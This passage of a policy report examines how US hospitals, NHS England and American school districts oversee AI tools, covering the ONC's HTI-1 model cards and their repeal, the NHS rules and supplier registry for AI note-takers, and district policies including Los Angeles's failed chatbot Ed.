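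The two analyses almost certainly differ in what they count. The federal figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models in 2023 are 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, close to those of Nong and colleagues. The wider federal figures also include hospitals that checked only some or a few of their models. Small differences in how the analysts treated missing answers and weighted responses could explain the remaining two-point difference on accuracy.

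On a comparable basis, the share of hospitals doing any evaluation barely changed between 2023 and 2024. The share checking all or most of their models rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias. That is a real improvement if the hospitals' answers are reliable, but more than two in five AI-using hospitals still lacked bias checks or monitoring for most of their models.

In 2024, only about 3% to 5% of hospitals answered "no" when asked about each of accuracy checks, bias checks and monitoring. More answered "don't know", with 15% doing so on accuracy, 21% on bias and 18% on monitoring. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. If that person does not know whether anyone monitors the models, the hospital probably does not monitor them systematically.

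The figures may also make hospitals look better than they are. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and better-run hospitals may have been more likely to take part. The analysts gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that were less likely to respond, but this cannot correct for that bias. The percentages also don't measure how good the evaluations were, since a quick look at a few records would count the same as a study as thorough as Michigan's.

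About two-thirds of the hospitals that used AI had a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI. Three-quarters made more than one group responsible for evaluation, and a quarter named four groups. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where the staff who use a financial model, the risk managers and the auditors each check it. The comparison holds only if the groups do different work. If each group assumes another has tested the model, four groups provide less protection than one that tests it.

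The survey closed in September 2024, before vendors had to provide model cards, so it cannot show whether the cards helped. They did not cause the improvement between 2023 and 2024, except perhaps through preparation for the new rule. More recent evidence suggests that hospitals still struggle. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 federal officials summarised responses to a request for information and said that the health sector wanted support with governance and help in evaluating AI tools.

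### The divide between hospitals

Small and independent hospitals use much less predictive AI. These are the 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues:

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Comparison group | Uses predictive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% |
| Critical access | 50% | All others | 80% |
| Rural | 56% | Urban | 81% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 400 beds or more | 96% |
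| Other record vendors | 50% | Market-leading record vendor | 90% |

The gap in AI use between independent hospitals and those in larger systems was 50 percentage points in 2023 and 49 in 2024. The smaller and more isolated hospitals that did use AI were also less likely to evaluate it on local data. Low use is not in itself a safety failure, because a hospital that cannot check a model may be wise not to use it.

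The survey counts hospitals, and hospitals in the same system can share an evaluation, so its national averages represent fewer separate evaluations than they seem to. When CommonSpirit's committee evaluates a model, each of the system's 150 hospitals could truthfully report an evaluation. A test on a whole system's data can also hide a model's poor performance at one hospital with unusual patients.

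A hospital's choice of record software affects which AI it has, because the software comes with AI. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 80% had models from their record vendor, 52% had models from other companies and 50% had built their own. A small hospital that switches to the leading vendor gains dozens of features at once and must decide which ones to turn on. Regulators had reason to start with record vendors, since one rule for these vendors would reach most hospitals that use AI.

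### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets the standards for certified health record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. ONC used this leverage in its HTI-1 rule, which it finalised in the winter of 2023 to 2024.

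HTI-1 covered "predictive decision support interventions". Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of these as technology that supports decisions using models that "derive relationships from training data" and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Vendors did not have to offer such a tool, but those that did had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, which the rule called source attributes.

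The vendor had to state who developed the tool, who funded it, what it predicted, whom it was for and which uses fell outside its scope. The vendor also had to describe the training and test data, how it had validated the tool, how well the tool performed and how it would be maintained. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the vendor had to state whether the tool used particular demographic data, such as race or age. According to AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, the purpose was to help organisations judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

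Such a card would have helped buyers of Epic's first sepsis model by drawing their attention to the training data and to how Epic had measured accuracy. That might have prompted someone to ask when Epic counted sepsis as having started. But the card would not have shown how the model performed on Michigan's patients.

HTI-1 required vendors to fill in the attributes only for tools they supplied themselves. For a tool from another company, the record software just had to give the hospital a place to enter them. For some items, including validation by outsiders, a vendor could state that no information was available. A committee can still conclude from a blank entry that either nobody independent has tested the tool or the vendor will not share the result.

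Vendors also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools and publish a summary of how they did so. The cards went to users of the software, so outside researchers and patients could not necessarily read them.

### Why the government removed them

In December 2025, less than a year after the model card requirements took effect, ONC proposed to abolish them in a rule called HTI-5. The final rule came out on October 26, 2026. It removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The overview page of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* had listed 34 criteria for removal in the proposal. ONC dropped its plan to remove the privacy and security criteria but kept its plan to abolish the model card requirements.

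The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), gives the most detailed reasoning. ASTP/ONC, as the agency was then called, said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed a source attribute. It also had no public evidence that the cards had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on its own data. It concluded that it had been wrong to expect the information to help organisations choose tools.

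This is weak support for such a firm conclusion. The cards had been in use for less than a year, and nobody had to report whether they read them. A committee that rejected a tool because of its card would have had little reason to publish that. Vendors may have been able to count how often users opened the cards, but the proposal cites no such count. It bases its claim that clinicians lacked the time or background to use the cards on an April 2025 letter from the vendors' trade association, written less than four months after the requirement began.

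HTI-1's impact analysis predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose more sensitive models. ASTP/ONC has since said that such benefits are not appearing. The forecast was probably too optimistic, since a hospital can read a model card and still have no better sepsis model to buy. The government expects HTI-5 to save $108.1 million a year, which it converts to a present value of $1.55 billion by discounting at 7% indefinitely. These estimates cover the whole rule, so they do not show how much the model cards cost.

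The agency had a stronger argument when it pointed to uneven treatment. Health record vendors had to disclose information about their AI tools, while other technology companies selling similar products did not. ONC said it lacked the legal authority to apply one policy to all of them. The vendors' complaint was fair, but Congress could also have resolved it by giving ONC the authority to require disclosure from every company.

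President Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and a new order told agencies to review actions taken under the revoked one. In its proposal, the agency also cites these changes as a reason for removing the source attributes, but it acknowledges that it first proposed the attributes more than six months before the revoked order was issued.

A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some commenters said that the main readers had always been hospital governance, procurement and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside, and that these teams need the information when they buy a tool and later when they compare its performance with the vendor's promises. HTI-1 was consistent with this view, because it let vendors put the attributes behind a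 link. The objection is a good answer to the point about busy clinicians, but it does not prove that committees used the cards, and neither side has published figures on that.

In the final rule, ONC acknowledges the value of transparency but repeats that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the burden discouraged investment. It adds that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes the requirements it abolishes across the programme as "burdensome and unnecessary". The EHR Association (2026), which represents the record vendors, said it was pleased that the agency had adopted a number of its recommendations.

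### What the other regulators cover

Much decision support software is legally not a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. Congress created this exemption in 2016. Software qualifies if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
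- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software for hospital administration, including billing and scheduling, is also exempt. These were the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI in the national survey. Among hospitals that used AI, the share applying it to billing rose from 36% to 61% between 2023 and 2024, and the share applying it to scheduling rose from 51% to 67%.

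In January 2026 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption more generously. Under its 2022 guidance, software counted as a device if it gave a clinician a single recommendation instead of a set of options. The agency now does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A hospital then has to judge for itself whether the recommendation is sound and whether its staff can check it.

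HTI-5 is hard to reconcile with the fourth condition. Congress exempted this software on the assumption that clinicians can examine the basis for its advice. One of ONC's reasons for abolishing the cards was that most clinicians have neither the time nor the training to read about how a model works. If ONC is right, the exemption relies on a check that many clinicians do not perform, which is a reason to give the information to someone who will perform it.

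The anti-discrimination rule does cover exempt software, but it puts the duty on hospitals. Those that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. HTI-1 required record vendors to disclose some of this information. That requirement ends on December 28, but the hospitals' duty remains. The anti-discrimination rule also does not address a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

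### Whether contracts can replace the cards

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require an updated set with every new version of a model. Unlike HTI-1, a contract can bind any vendor, including companies that make no record software, and can let the hospital cancel if the vendor's answers turn out to be false. Vendors have already written cards for the tools they sold in 2025 and 2026, so supplying them should cost little at first.

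But hospitals differ greatly in how much bargaining power they have when they negotiate contracts. CommonSpirit can make disclosure a condition of a deal that covers 150 hospitals. A 25-bed hospital will more often have to accept the vendor's standard terms. HTI-1 gave both the same information, and probably helped the small hospital more, because a large system could have demanded the information anyway.

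Hospitals also have difficulty getting disclosures about tools they already use. A hospital with several years left on its contract may have to wait until renewal to add a disclosure clause, even if the vendor changes the model every few months.

Contracts also tend to keep information private. If each hospital negotiates its own questions, the answers will come in different formats, and confidentiality clauses may prevent committees from comparing them. Michigan's researchers had complained about this kind of secrecy around Epic's sepsis model. A common template would help. CHAI has published a model card that any vendor can fill in, and some city governments already ask vendors to complete a voluntary standard fact sheet. Hospitals that buy together could require a common template, but vendors would still decide what to put in it unless the contract defined an adequate answer.

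North Country expects to switch to Epic's record software in spring 2027, with many new AI features for clinical care and billing. Its vendor questionnaire covers validation, bias testing and maintenance, much as the federal rule did, but by then no federal certification rule will require Epic to answer.

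## NHS England's rules for AI note-takers

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, sets out what suppliers and buyers of AI note-takers should do and keeps a national list of suppliers that say they comply. A general practitioner (GP) practice that wants a note-taker therefore does not have to write its own supplier questionnaire, the way North Country's committee did in Vermont. NHS England leaves each hospital and GP practice to decide whether a product is safe to use with its own patients.

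### How the tools work and fail

The NHS calls AI note-takers ambient voice technology. A phone or microphone records the consultation, speech recognition software transcribes it, and a large language model condenses the transcript into a note. Many products also suggest clinical codes and draft letters. The clinician should correct the note before it enters the patient's record.

Errors can enter at each stage. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking heart clinic, reports that the software transcribed the stomach medicine pantoprazole as "plantenzorg" (plant care), an error a doctor will spot at once. In another draft, the software turned a patient's account of their history of cancer into advice from the cardiologist: "Advice: continue chemotherapy". According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two of three commercial products added made-up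 physical examination findings to their notes of telephone consultations.

Published error rates look low when researchers count by sentence. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians reviewed nearly 13,000 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. But a note has many sentences. If a note has 20, and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing an invention, the chance of at least one invention in the note is

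1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰ ≈ 26%.

The true share would be lower if inventions cluster in a few bad notes.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial products on the same 142 consultations, some recorded in UK general practices. The researchers had two AI models try to refute each suspected error that seemed important, and 618 errors in 565 notes remained. In one consultation, two products recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly taken it back.

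Omissions made up 23% of those errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Much of that difference probably comes from how the researchers counted. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the one other study that counted by note. Their method may also miss omissions, because the companion paper on AI judges found that they do little better than chance at noticing them. A hospital therefore can't rely on a second AI model to check the first one's notes for omissions.

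Clinicians find omissions hard to catch because they have to compare the note with their memory of the conversation. NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026) puts the expected saving at up to two or three minutes per consultation, but careful checking uses up some of that time.

The choice of product matters. BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) summarises a study that found "great disparity" between products and none that was perfect. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six primary care tools and found omissions or deleted words in the output of all six. A 2025 study of five products, led by Taylor Anderson, found an average of 3.0 errors per case, according to The Hospitalist. Human notes also contain errors, but when researchers gave 11 AI tools and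 18 clinicians recordings of the same standardised visits, the AI notes scored lower on all ten measures of quality, according to RT, a respiratory care magazine.

### How England divides the checking

The English system centres on two safety standards. DCB0129 requires the maker of a digital health product to identify how it could harm patients, reduce those risks and set out the evidence in a safety case. DCB0160 requires the organisation that deploys the product to do the same for its own setting. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, 2025) explains that a maker can use one DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but each customer needs its own DCB0160 assessment.

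Suppliers complete a form for NHS buyers called the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), which includes DCB0129 and also covers areas such as data protection and security. NHS England has since cut the number of questions by a quarter, mainly to remove overlap with other checks. Some products must also be registered as medical devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

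| Check | Who does the work | Who else looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 | Supplier | The buyer, if it asks for the safety case |
| DCB0160 | Hospital or practice | Nobody routinely |
| DTAC | Supplier | The buyer |
| Class I device registration | Supplier | No outside certifier |
| National supplier registry | Supplier | A procurement team checks that the documents are complete |

Class I is the lowest-risk category of medical device. A maker needs certification from an outside body only from Class IIa upwards.

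### What a practice must do before use

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies to two-doctor practices as well as teaching hospitals. A practice starts by collecting the supplier's safety case, its DTAC form and evidence that the product has worked in a similar NHS setting. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), from a committee that represents local GPs, includes a template letter for requesting these. It also includes questions about how long the supplier keeps recordings and whether it uses patient data to train AI. The practice should consult its integrated care board (ICB), the regional body that plans NHS services, before it agrees to a pilot or signs anything.

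The practice then needs a named clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in the standards. The officer oversees the hazard log, which lists how the product could contribute to harm, how severe and how likely each hazard is, and what the practice will do about it. For example, the log might include the hazard that a note records an examination that did not happen. A second doctor could then rely on the recorded normal abdominal examination and delay a referral. A practice that does half its consultations by telephone should rate this hazard as more likely than one that sees most patients in person, and might remove the examination heading from its template for calls. The officer uses the log to argue, in a safety case, that the remaining risks are acceptable.

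A data protection impact assessment covers different questions, such as where the recordings go and on what legal basis. Essex LMC warns practices that this assessment alone does not satisfy the NHS requirements. Practices must tell patients about the recording beforehand and give them a chance to object.

The practice also has to connect the product to its record system, partly because staff who copy and paste notes can put them in the wrong patient's record. It trains its clinicians and may run a pilot of up to four months, though the supplier must still meet all the standards during the pilot. After launch, the practice should audit notes and collect performance data separately from the manufacturer. It should also check whether new functions change the product's legal status.

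### The 2025 warning and the registry

Many clinicians started using note-takers without any of this. On 9 June 2025 Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, wrote to NHS organisations that non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice". The Medical Republic's *NHS drops ‘medical device’ bomb on AI scribes in UK* quotes him as saying that both individuals and organisations were using them, through free trials or by buying them directly. He told organisations to stop using such products and said that any tool that summarised consultations needed at least Class I registration. Liability for a non-compliant tool would fall on the local trust, practice or individual clinician, according to the extract that Patient Safety Learning (2025) published. (A trust is an NHS organisation that runs hospitals or other services.)

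The letter gave doctors a strong reason to stop, but little help in finding a product they could use. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reviewed the market in November 2025 and found 118 AI note-takers. Only nine claimed Class I status, and the researchers could find just six of those on the MHRA's register. A GP following the June letter would have had to search the register and rule out about 95% of the products.

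NHS England set up a national registry, which Price-Forbes called a "tactical response" in Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. It opened on 16 January 2026 with 19 suppliers, and NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 by 8 October.

Under NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), suppliers certify themselves by submitting a completed DTAC assessment, a document on performance and monitoring, evidence of benefit (a case study is enough), a signed declaration and a video of up to three minutes for each function. A procurement team checks that the submission is complete and gives feedback on the videos. The process does not include testing the product on consultations that the supplier hasn't chosen. The registry still helps buyers because it puts the documents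 in one place and suppliers take a risk if they sign a false declaration.

A practice could easily mistake the registry for official approval. NHS England described the tools as "backed by the NHS" in its press release, but states in its guidance that it endorses none of the suppliers. The Royal College of Physicians, which represents hospital doctors, has called the registry "NHS-approved".

### The device rule changes

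The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on 29 July 2026, reversed part of the June 2025 position. A product is not a medical device if it is intended only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval. Most cases depend on the maker's stated purpose. In two of the MHRA's nine worked examples, the software does exactly the same thing, but only one product is a device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis".

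The Royal College of Physicians objected that a summary is never neutral, because the software selects what is important enough to include and so influences the next clinical decision. The College expects more of the responsibility for errors to fall on clinicians and trusts. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics also said the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomed the clarity.

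The college is right about how summaries work, and the studies of omissions support it. But Class I registration would not have required anyone outside the company to test for omissions. The main loss is oversight after sale. Makers of medical devices must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, but device law now places no such duty on makers of ordinary note-takers. The safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 still apply to these note-takers, and they matter more than before because of this change.

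NHS England revised its requirements the same day. The July version of its *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* no longer lists Class I registration among the things suppliers must demonstrate, but its opening paragraph still says they must have it. NHS England and the MHRA also told hospital boards in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), to make sure their contracts let them audit suppliers and deal with new risks, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

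### Whether organisations comply with DCB0160

The best evidence covers all digital health products, and note-takers are a small part of these. In early 2025 Oskrochi and his colleagues used freedom of information requests to ask 239 NHS organisations in England how many products they used and how many had safety cases. Of the products with usable data, 17% had both safety cases and 70% had neither. About 78% had no DCB0160 safety case. One trust, James Paget University Hospitals, reported using 352 systems and having both safety cases for 18 of them.

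The average organisation had both safety cases for 35% of its products, twice the share across all products combined. That can only happen if organisations with more products tend to comply less, which suggests they lack the staff. A follow-up by the same team, described in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, found that trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. The average trust reported 107 products. At 220 working days a year, that leaves fewer than three days a year per product for assessment, updates and incidents together, and many of these officers have other duties.

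A missing document does not prove that nobody assessed the product, and some organisations admitted that they kept no central register. Hospitals had used many of the products for years without known problems, though Oskrochi and his colleagues point out that faults in such systems have stayed hidden for up to 20 years. Some of the researchers sell clinical safety services, and one holds shares in Tortus, a note-taker company on the registry, but the NHS organisations supplied the figures. If anything, the figures may overstate how many products had a proper safety case, because the study counted lightly edited templates and copies of other hospitals' safety cases.

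The study left out GP practices, so nobody knows how many of them comply. They probably do worse than hospitals. SSLMCs, which represents GPs in Surrey and Sussex, says it is "unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own CSO" (clinical safety officer). Practitioner-level training costs £475 and places are limited. SSLMCs advises practices to ask their integrated care board (ICB) for help, but says many ICBs cannot yet provide it consistently. It adds that a practice without help is still responsible.

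Nobody routinely monitors compliance with either standard, although Care Quality Commission inspectors may ask how a hospital introduced a technology. The legal duty is also weaker than much of the guidance implies. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations must "have regard to" the current versions, but that revised versions could use newer powers to require both organisations and IT suppliers to comply. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026.

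Incident reports might not reveal the failures either. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety risks in England, is examining note-takers in hospitals and expects to report in summer 2027. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* warns that ways of recognising and reporting AI incidents are not yet mature enough to show whether new risks are being caught.

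### Central approval or local checks

Small practices have good reasons to want someone else to approve these products. They can't measure how often one leaves out information across hundreds of consultations, and there is little point in thousands of practices repeating the same test. British Medical Association officials have asked the NHS to help doctors choose safe software, according to Pharmacy Business.

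Buying together can achieve part of this. HTN reported that NHS Midlands bought one note-taker, Heidi, for all 1,239 GP practices and 15 trusts in its region. But if each organisation writes its own DCB0160 assessment, the region will need 1,254 of them for a single product. At two days each, that is more than 11 years of one person's work. Most practices would sensibly copy a shared version, but they might not add the hazards specific to their own practice.

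Central approval can also fail, as it did in Ontario. The Canadian province pre-qualified 20 suppliers from which its healthcare providers could buy note-takers. Crooks and Liars (2026) reported that the province's auditor general later reviewed tests of the 20 products on two simulated consultations and found problems with accuracy or completeness in every product. A doctor who bought from the list might have checked the notes less carefully because the government had recommended the product.

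The argument for local checks is that some hazards exist only in a particular place. A product may work well in a quiet room but badly with the accents of a practice's patients, or with a microphone at the far end of a desk. No central test can show whether the doctors in one surgery read their notes before signing them. The compliance study accepts this argument and proposes assessing products centrally and managing risks locally.

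That is a better division than England's present one. NHS England has centralised the paperwork but left small practices to judge accuracy, the part they are least able to check. It could run every registered product on the same set of recorded consultations, including telephone calls and a range of accents, and publish the errors. With 30 suppliers and the 142 consultations that Fox and colleagues used, this would produce 4,260 notes, about seven and a half times as many as they audited. Clinicians would have to read at least a sample, because AI judges miss omissions. NHS England would also have to repeat the test when suppliers changed their models. Practices could then use their hazard logs for telephone calls, microphones and their own doctors' habits.

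## School districts: Chicago's approved list and Los Angeles's failed chatbot

American school districts, like England's GP practices, have to judge more products than they can test. Chicago Public Schools handles this with a list of approved products. Since December 2025 it has also blocked unapproved third-party generative AI products on its network.

### What a tool must pass

Chicago Public Schools' *AI Tools* names three products for general use: Google's Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, and Gemini Notebook, which answers questions about documents the user uploads. Every approved vendor has signed an agreement not to store data from the district's users or train models on it. Copilot offers OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude Opus on those terms, but only to people who sign in through their district account. Someone who opens a personal account with a district email address gets similar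 software without the agreement, so Chicago's approval depends more on the contract and the account than on the model.

The district lists hundreds of more specialised products, along with products that failed, in a catalogue it updates every July. It invites new proposals once a year, and approval can take up to 18 months. That is a long time for this kind of software. For example, the tool that drafts replies to Emory's patients changed models twice in under nine months.

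Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026) reports that in most districts, the vendor signs a data processing agreement and completes a security questionnaire, and the district then carries out legal, privacy and security reviews. Allentown, Pennsylvania, also requires chat logs to remain the district's property. These steps establish who may hold a pupil's data and what they may do with it, but they don't test whether the tool teaches well.

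Chicago asks more of schools that want to pilot a generative AI tool. A committee reviews the expected effect on learning, the plan for collecting data and the proposed measures of success. It then assesses the pilot at three points before making a final recommendation. These pilot reviews are the part of Chicago's process most likely to identify a tool that works as advertised but doesn't help pupils.

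The district prefers to build its own tools for high-stakes uses. Its main example so far is CPS Assist, a set of chatbots that answer questions for departments such as transport and human resources. Building a tool gives the district more control over it, but also means the district is evaluating its own work.

### What reviewers seldom test

Most districts buy AI through a process designed for ordinary software, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*. That process rarely includes a structured review of a tool's training data or of how well it works for different groups of pupils. New York City Public Schools, the country's largest district, acknowledges in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* that its mandatory review covers privacy and security, but that it still has to build the capacity to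 evaluate bias, effects on equity and whether a tool helps pupils learn.

Schools therefore tend to discover errors after they start using a tool. A researcher at Arizona State University told Stateline that a middle school teacher piloting an AI tool noticed, as did the pupils, that it misread or unfairly penalised pupils still learning English. In Baltimore County, an AI security camera system mistook a bag of chips for a gun. Testing on varied examples before launch might have caught either error, though a camera that is right 99.9% of the time will still raise false alarms if it examines thousands of objects a day.

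Effects on learning are harder to measure than accuracy, because a pupil may get a correct answer from a chatbot without doing the thinking. Sumner County, Tennessee, tried a reading tool called Coursemojo for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms. The other half could serve as a comparison group, unless the district chose its most enthusiastic teachers for the trial. Sumner kept the tool, but Stateline gives no reading scores for either group.

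A privacy review also cannot show how a chatbot responds to a child in distress. To find out, reviewers would have to write realistic conversations, including some in which a pupil starts with homework and hints at self-harm only much later, and ask school counsellors to judge the chatbot's replies. They would need to repeat this whenever the model changed. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2026) warns staff that pupils may use AI as a personal counsellor and calls for safety and fairness reviews of AI in student services. It leaves districts to decide how and why they use AI.

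Some districts do look at behaviour. Boulder Valley in Colorado blocked ChatGPT in March 2026 because of two new or planned features, group chats and an adult mode, according to Axios' *BVSD blocks ChatGPT over new safety concerns* (2026). The district could not monitor the group chats and feared bullying. It decided by reading about the features, which takes much less expertise than testing how a model talks to children. It still had to notice them, and a vendor can add a feature at any time.

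### Separate rules for staff and pupils

Many districts reduce the need for testing by keeping pupils away from general chatbots. *AI Tools*, from Prince George's County Public Schools in Maryland, lists Gemini, ChatGPT Enterprise and Copilot for staff. Its entry for pupils' general chatbots is "None at this time". Pupils may use narrower products, such as Quill for writing, Adobe Firefly in high school graphic arts, and Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo for college entrance test preparation and advanced mathematics.

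A narrow purpose makes a tool easier to check. A reviewer can test a calculus tutor on typical questions, but nobody can list everything a pupil might ask Gemini. However, a narrow product may still run on a general model (Khanmigo launched on GPT-4), so reviewers also need to see what happens when a pupil changes the subject.

Other districts set different limits. Denver blocked ChatGPT for pupils in January 2026 but let them use Gemini through district accounts, as its chief information officer, Charles (2026), told families. Charlotte-Mecklenburg in North Carolina bans most AI tools for teachers as well as pupils, and trains staff on the few it approves.

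New York City's earlier guidance sorted uses of AI by traffic-light colours. The city's policy for the 2026–27 school year is stricter. Pupils in grade 8 and below, including those in the city's classes for two-year-olds, may not use generative AI, except as assistive technology or for certain other needs of disabled pupils and English learners. High schools may apply to join one of five pilots, and each pupil may take part in only one. Staff may plan lessons with approved AI tools but may not use AI to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide whether a pupil moves up a year.

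The city chose pilot tools partly because they leave pupils to do their own thinking, and it sets how much time pupils spend on each one. For example, Quill gets 15 minutes a week, and Intel's AI course gets one class period. Such short use limits the harm a bad tool could do, but it also makes any benefit harder to detect. The city was still developing a "limited evaluation plan" when it announced the pilots.

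### Phones and homes

Blocking AI on a school's network does not block it on a pupil's phone using mobile data. The Center for Democracy and Technology found that 86% of students and 85% of teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, according to CBS News' *AI use in schools and classrooms is booming*. A quarter of students said they used it every day. These figures predate the recent bans, but most of the bans do not cover use at home.

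Approved tools can account for a small share of a pupil's AI use. If a New York pupil uses Quill in class for 15 minutes a week and a chatbot at home for 15 minutes each school night, the city has reviewed the tool used for only 15 of the 90 minutes, or 17%, and that tool is probably the safer of the two.

Los Angeles Unified, the second-largest district, blocked generative AI on school laptops and tablets for about 378,000 students at the start of September 2026. Until then, students aged 13 and over could use AI under supervision after a lesson on digital citizenship. Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the district cannot stop students from using AI for schoolwork on their own devices. The filter applies on a personal device when a student is signed in to a district profile, but the student can avoid it by signing out.

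The filter blocks websites and apps that its maker has categorised as AI tools. That catches ChatGPT, but AI also comes built into other software. Gemini can appear when pupils search on school Chromebooks, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). North Country Hospital had the same problem with features that vendors added to software it already ran.

Critics argue that the bans hurt poorer children most. Jean-Claude Brizard, a former head of Chicago's schools, told Education Week (2026) that children from better-off families will learn to use AI at home, while New York's poor children "will be the ones who will suffer". Many poorer pupils also have phones, so they may lose supervised teaching more than access to AI. New York partly addresses this by requiring every high school student to take two 45-minute modules on AI. Younger pupils are exempt, although many already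 have access to chatbots.

The blocks still stop a school from handing a child an unreviewed chatbot, and they keep records typed into school computers away from companies with no contract. But a school has to rely on teaching and parents for most of what pupils do with AI.

### "Ed" in Los Angeles

Los Angeles had a much more ambitious plan for AI two years before it blocked these tools. In March 2024 its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, introduced "Ed", a chatbot that appeared as an animated sun. Pupils and parents could ask Ed in many languages about grades, lunch menus or when a school bus would arrive, and Ed would draw up a learning plan for each pupil. Education Week (2024) reported that the district hoped Ed would help pupils catch up on what they had missed in the pandemic.

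The district had hired AllHere, a start-up that Joanna Smith-Griffin founded in 2016, to build Ed for up to $6 million over five years. Until then, AllHere's main product had been a system that texted parents to reduce absences. Ed had to connect dozens of the district's digital tools and draw on records of grades, attendance and special education. Company leaders were proudest of these connections when they demonstrated the chatbot to reporters, according to EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024).

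Three months after the launch, AllHere furloughed most of its staff and Smith-Griffin left. The district took Ed offline because nobody at AllHere was left to supervise it. Most pupils had never used the chatbot. LA School Report found that the district had already paid about $3 million, half the price of its five-year contract. AllHere filed for bankruptcy late that summer.

Chris Whiteley, AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April, had meanwhile warned the district, its inspector general and state officials about Ed's handling of pupil data. He told Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower*, that none of them had replied. His main claims were these:

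- Ed attached a pupil's personal information to every prompt, even when the question did not need it. In response to "Hello", it returned the pupil's grades and progress towards graduation.
- It shared these prompts with other companies unnecessarily, and some of those companies logged the data.
- Servers outside the United States processed seven out of every eight requests.

Whiteley gave the reporters source code that set out the processing on foreign servers. The public evidence that the company misused pupil data consists of one former employee's account and the code he supplied, though the Federation of American Scientists states the misuse as fact. *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024) reported that the district's inspector general opened an inquiry and interviewed Whiteley in July 2024, after Ed had gone offline. In a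 separate incident that June, hackers offered Los Angeles pupil records for sale, and the district said it had found no connection to AllHere.

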